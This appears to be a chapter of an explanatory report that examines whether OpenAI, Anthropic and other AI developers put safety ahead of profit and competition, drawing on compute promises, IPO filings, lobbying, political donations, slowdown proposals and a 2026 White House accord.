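When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, after the team's co-leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the company never kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close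 to using 20%.

Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have left with a grievance. But Leike had complained publicly that his team struggled to get computing power, and Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI could have answered the report by publishing the team's share of computing power.

The wording of the promise made it hard to check. According to Fortune, the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or most of the total at the end. OpenAI had also based the promise on the computing power it owned or had on order in July 2023. If its computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, that 20% would equal 5% of the company's capacity a year later and less than 0.1% by July 2027. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving the problem a tiny share of its resources.

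A promise like this helps a company even if it is never kept, because researchers choose employers partly by their attitude to safety. Lazzaro (2024), writing in Fortune the same month, suggested that distrust of Altman was helping Anthropic and other rivals to recruit. *AI safety has 12 months left*, which also treats staff as a check on the companies, argues that researchers are leaving the largest developers because they cannot get computing power for their own ideas, and that Anthropic loses noticeably fewer people, partly because its staff share a commitment to safety. The broken promise is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the headcount, because the company chose how much computing power to promise, benefited from announcing it and then reportedly used the chips for something else.

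### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes its finances and risks. Anthropic's draft leaked in September 2026, and the company filed publicly in October. American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to list safety research separately. An S-1 can therefore show the pressure on a developer more easily than its priorities.

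Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports from a leaked draft of the prospectus that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion. The company lost $42 billion that year, though about $34 billion was an accounting charge on financing that could convert into shares. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue, and many large clients had no long-term contract. These finances make it hard for Anthropic to let a rival's model stay ahead for long.

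In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the public version of the filing lists commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. That is about 27 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in April. The company had $131 billion in hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. In its first safety policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its cash would cover a fairly long one, but the commitments make a pause harder to afford, because unless Anthropic can renegotiate them, it will owe the money whether or not it has a new model to sell.

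Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the same list of risk factors covers the company's dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the list at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public.

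The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, because shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk but rarely for including an unnecessary one. Mowshowitz thinks the company played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning extinction briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also thinks it understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, this is more interesting than the warning, because one would expect a company that talked about catastrophe to impress investors to emphasize it most in the document it wrote for them.

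In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Yet self-improvement is the process that Amodei most wants governments to limit. Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not, but the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing down has to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic can consistently support industry-wide limits while developing AI quickly until they exist, but its investors are funding the rapid development.

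New shareholders will have little power to demand more speed because the founders keep control through a special class of share. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which weakens one of the checks on them. The founders and employees would also receive much of the gain from a higher share price.

### OpenAI's postponed share offering

In September, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

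The delay spares OpenAI the stock market's quarterly scrutiny during a difficult period, but it also postpones the day when employees and early investors can easily sell their shares. Private investors want a return too, and a company that can raise $30 billion without going public gives up much less by waiting than one that needs the money. OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, which would have been awkward to explain in a prospectus. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of Altman's statement that people inside OpenAI had warned its executives about safety months before the first break-ins, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings.

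The scale of spending makes it hard for either company to slow down for long. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Developers have to earn a profit on that investment, and customers can switch to cheaper open-weight models if the leaders stop improving. Daniel Kokotajlo told Mills that he still gives talks to OpenAI's staff, and that people at the companies keep asking one another whether they should stop.

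### What developers asked legislators to change

Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. The following month, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the draft AI Act. The company had argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a label that came with strict requirements. The European Parliament's draft ended up close to what OpenAI wanted. A company can favour regulation and still think a particular clause is badly designed, so one such case is weak evidence of its priorities, and a pattern of similar lobbying would be stronger evidence.

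In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, and would have let the state sue them. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive engineers and companies out of California and that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and to drop a proposed new agency. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, its CEO, Dario Amodei, told the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Supporters of the original text could reasonably resent Anthropic for helping to weaken the bill more than they valued its later help in defending it.

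The two companies disagreed again in 2025 over SB 53, now California's AI safety law. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That summer, OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, one of the bill's supporters. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great". OpenAI said it was investigating whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had funded its critics.

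Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. The bill would protect AI developers from liability for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, provided that they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A developer's position on liability is unusually revealing about its priorities, because liability is one of the few things that would make a purely selfish company pay for harm to strangers.

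When OpenAI's leaders began calling for restraint in September 2026, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose in private what they supported in public. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states as an example, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents to the public.

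Three months earlier, OpenAI had proposed outside audits in a blueprint for a federal law. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objects to fifty sets of state rules and wants a single national set. But a federal law may take years, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that this one would take longer than it looks. The critique argues that the duties in the blueprint have to come in a certain order and depend on "unstated prerequisites", and it names the audits among the requirements affected. If OpenAI defeats state audit requirements while it waits for Congress, there will be no mandatory audits in the meantime. OpenAI could show that it objects only to a patchwork of state rules by supporting state audits that would lapse once a federal system began.

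OpenAI has also supported the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan. Transformer reported in December 2026 that the revised version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but contains no binding federal safety standards. It would leave stronger state laws in force. If OpenAI also supports that version, its support is hard to dismiss as a way of overriding the states.

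### Money for political groups

AI companies differ more in their political giving than in their public statements. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), campaigns against state AI laws that it considers burdensome. Its main founding donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Greg Brockman has described these as personal gifts that serve the same mission as OpenAI.

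Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target because of the RAISE Act. When New York's governor signed a weakened version of the act in December 2025, OpenAI expressed support for it while the company's president, Brockman, was paying for a campaign against the act's author. OpenAI does not control what Brockman does with his own money, but legislators deciding whether to oppose the company are unlikely to distinguish carefully between his spending and the company's.

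In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is better evidence of Anthropic's policy preferences than a speech, because the company spent its own money to make regulation more likely and angered an administration that could hurt it. But a company that wanted rules that suited it would also make such a donation. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs, which support candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections.

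The industry has won some of what it wanted in Washington. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. It set a voluntary review period of 30 days, down from 90 in the previous draft. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter period the industry's "latest victory" in avoiding heavier oversight. Neither account makes clear which developers asked for the change.

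### The calls for a slowdown

By September the leaders of the same industry were asking for restraint. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea of slowing down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, set out the international agreements that Amodei wants, from the easiest to the hardest:

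- a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of new models for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself
- a limit on the overall pace of development, or even a pause.

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other. He argued that a country would give up little of its strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that safety cases and monitoring had significant costs, which he considered worth paying. He promised to follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

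Amodei turned the idea into proposals for legislation in November. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new generation would otherwise arrive every six months, and each were delayed by the full wait, the interval would grow to eight or nine months, cutting the pace by a quarter to a third. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

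Apart from hosting evaluators, the leaders offered only to slow down if their competitors did too or if governments made them. This condition seems reasonable under the economic models, but it also lets a company call for a slowdown while giving up little as long as governments refuse. The Trump administration refused at once. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had already said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary coordination was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

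The calls for a slowdown carried some financial risk for Anthropic, which was about to seek money from investors. Bradley Olson of Axios reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay as investors considered what a slowdown would do to economic growth.

### What the White House accord commits companies to

The administration offered a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order of the same day, which only changed the government's term for AI to "Super Intelligence". The order placed no safety duties on the companies.

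*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord in which companies that train and release frontier models agree to set up four layers of control. The companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside evaluator will check them again. A committee of independent directors will oversee the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

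The companies wrote that they were "committed to doing this" and that it might eventually make sense to put the steps into law. But the accord contains no penalties, and Gan points out that it does not require companies to publish their audit results or limit how fast they develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding". In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

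OpenAI and Anthropic already had versions of most of these controls. The accord would require more of a company like xAI, which would struggle to staff a separate checking team if it still had only two or three people on safety. The accord resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years because nobody can punish a company for ignoring it, although Responsible Care began without outside audits. Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, thanks to Trump. In October the White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

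Gan's model suggests that the accord could make AI somewhat safer without slowing the race, because each developer would still gain as much from speeding up. Codifying the four layers would make them enforceable but would not change that incentive.

### Regulatory capture and hype

Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture too. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley has argued for years that regulation tends to protect established companies. Both have pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead.

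Their case is that the leading AI companies could benefit from strict regulation even without a conspiracy. These companies say the technology is too dangerous for ordinary competition. Amodei wants the government to exempt them from some antitrust rules so that they can agree on safety standards and limits to progress. They would probably help write those standards. The evaluators who applied them would come from a small field in which, as Bradley Olson notes, many organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and use those companies' models for free. A strict regime might also restrict Chinese open-weight models, which many American businesses use because they are cheap. The leading companies could then spend less on competing to build better models and keep selling their existing ones.

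Some evidence fits this account. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials at the White House to settle a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller developers objected. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" must not write the rules for such an important technology. Gan's model also supports part of the charge. Its slow common rule maximises the developers' joint profits, so a cartel that cared nothing for the public would also ask for it.

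The claim that safety laws crush small companies is weaker, because California's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. According to the law firm Haug Partners, so do those in the draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte. If compliance cost a fixed $20 million, a company with $200 million in revenue would pay nothing instead of 10% of its revenue. The burden would be heaviest for a challenger that had just passed the threshold, at up to 4% of revenue, compared with 0.4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

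A related charge is that the warnings are hype, meant to advertise the product or to distract from problems such as plagiarism and water use. Alexander calls both versions, along with the capture charge, "clearly false". He argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

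Concern about AI's danger has strong support from independent experts. Besides the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, Alexander cites Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Bengio began campaigning about the danger in 2023 and had no major AI company to promote. Hinton is a slightly weaker example of an independent expert because he had worked at Google. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried, so commercial interest does not reliably push people towards alarm.

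Amodei feared superintelligence in 2013, and Alexander describes more specific concerns and plans from 2017. In a podcast that year, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race in which safety would slide and hoped to make AI organisations cooperate. He also hired Page Hedley that year, a former public-interest lawyer who proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. The idea of pacing AI through cooperation is therefore years older than Anthropic and its planned share offering.

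The same episode reflects badly on OpenAI. Hedley told The New Yorker that Brockman did not see how the plan would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking, "How do we win?" This is one person's memory of old meetings, and Amodei and Brockman were rivals. But Brockman is now OpenAI's president, a signatory of the accord and a large donor to the campaign against state AI laws. The evidence that clears Amodei of inventing the danger also supports the other complaint, that companies put profit and competition ahead of safety when they conflict.

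Recent events also make the warnings look like a poor sales strategy. The warnings unsettled markets shortly before Anthropic's share offering and gave a hostile administration a reason to attack the company. But customers kept buying, and Anthropic's reputation for caution helps it recruit, so the warnings could still benefit the company overall.

Alexander's reply shows that the companies did not make up the danger, but not that their proposals are fair. A person can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still favour the remedy that suits their employer. Gavin Baker made this point when he called Amodei sincere and his plan good for business. The terms of a proposal are a better guide to its fairness than its author's motives. An equal limit on everyone's speed suits the leader because it preserves the existing order. A waiting period that applies only to a much stronger model hurts the leader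 most, because rivals can catch up in the meantime. Amodei's proposed wait is closer to the second kind, which counts against the charge that he wants to freeze Anthropic's lead. His request for an antitrust waiver is easier to criticise, since the companies that received it would be the ones agreeing on the limits.

Gan finds another way to slow the race, one that the leaders would find much less comfortable. If every developer immediately published all its discoveries about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. In the model, they slow down as much as they would under the best common rule. Amodei has not proposed this. It would destroy the advantage that Anthropic's investors are paying for, but it would also give the discoveries to foreign rivals, as Gan acknowledges, and to anyone who wanted to misuse them. A developer that cared only about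 profit would therefore refuse to publish, but so might one that cared only about safety.
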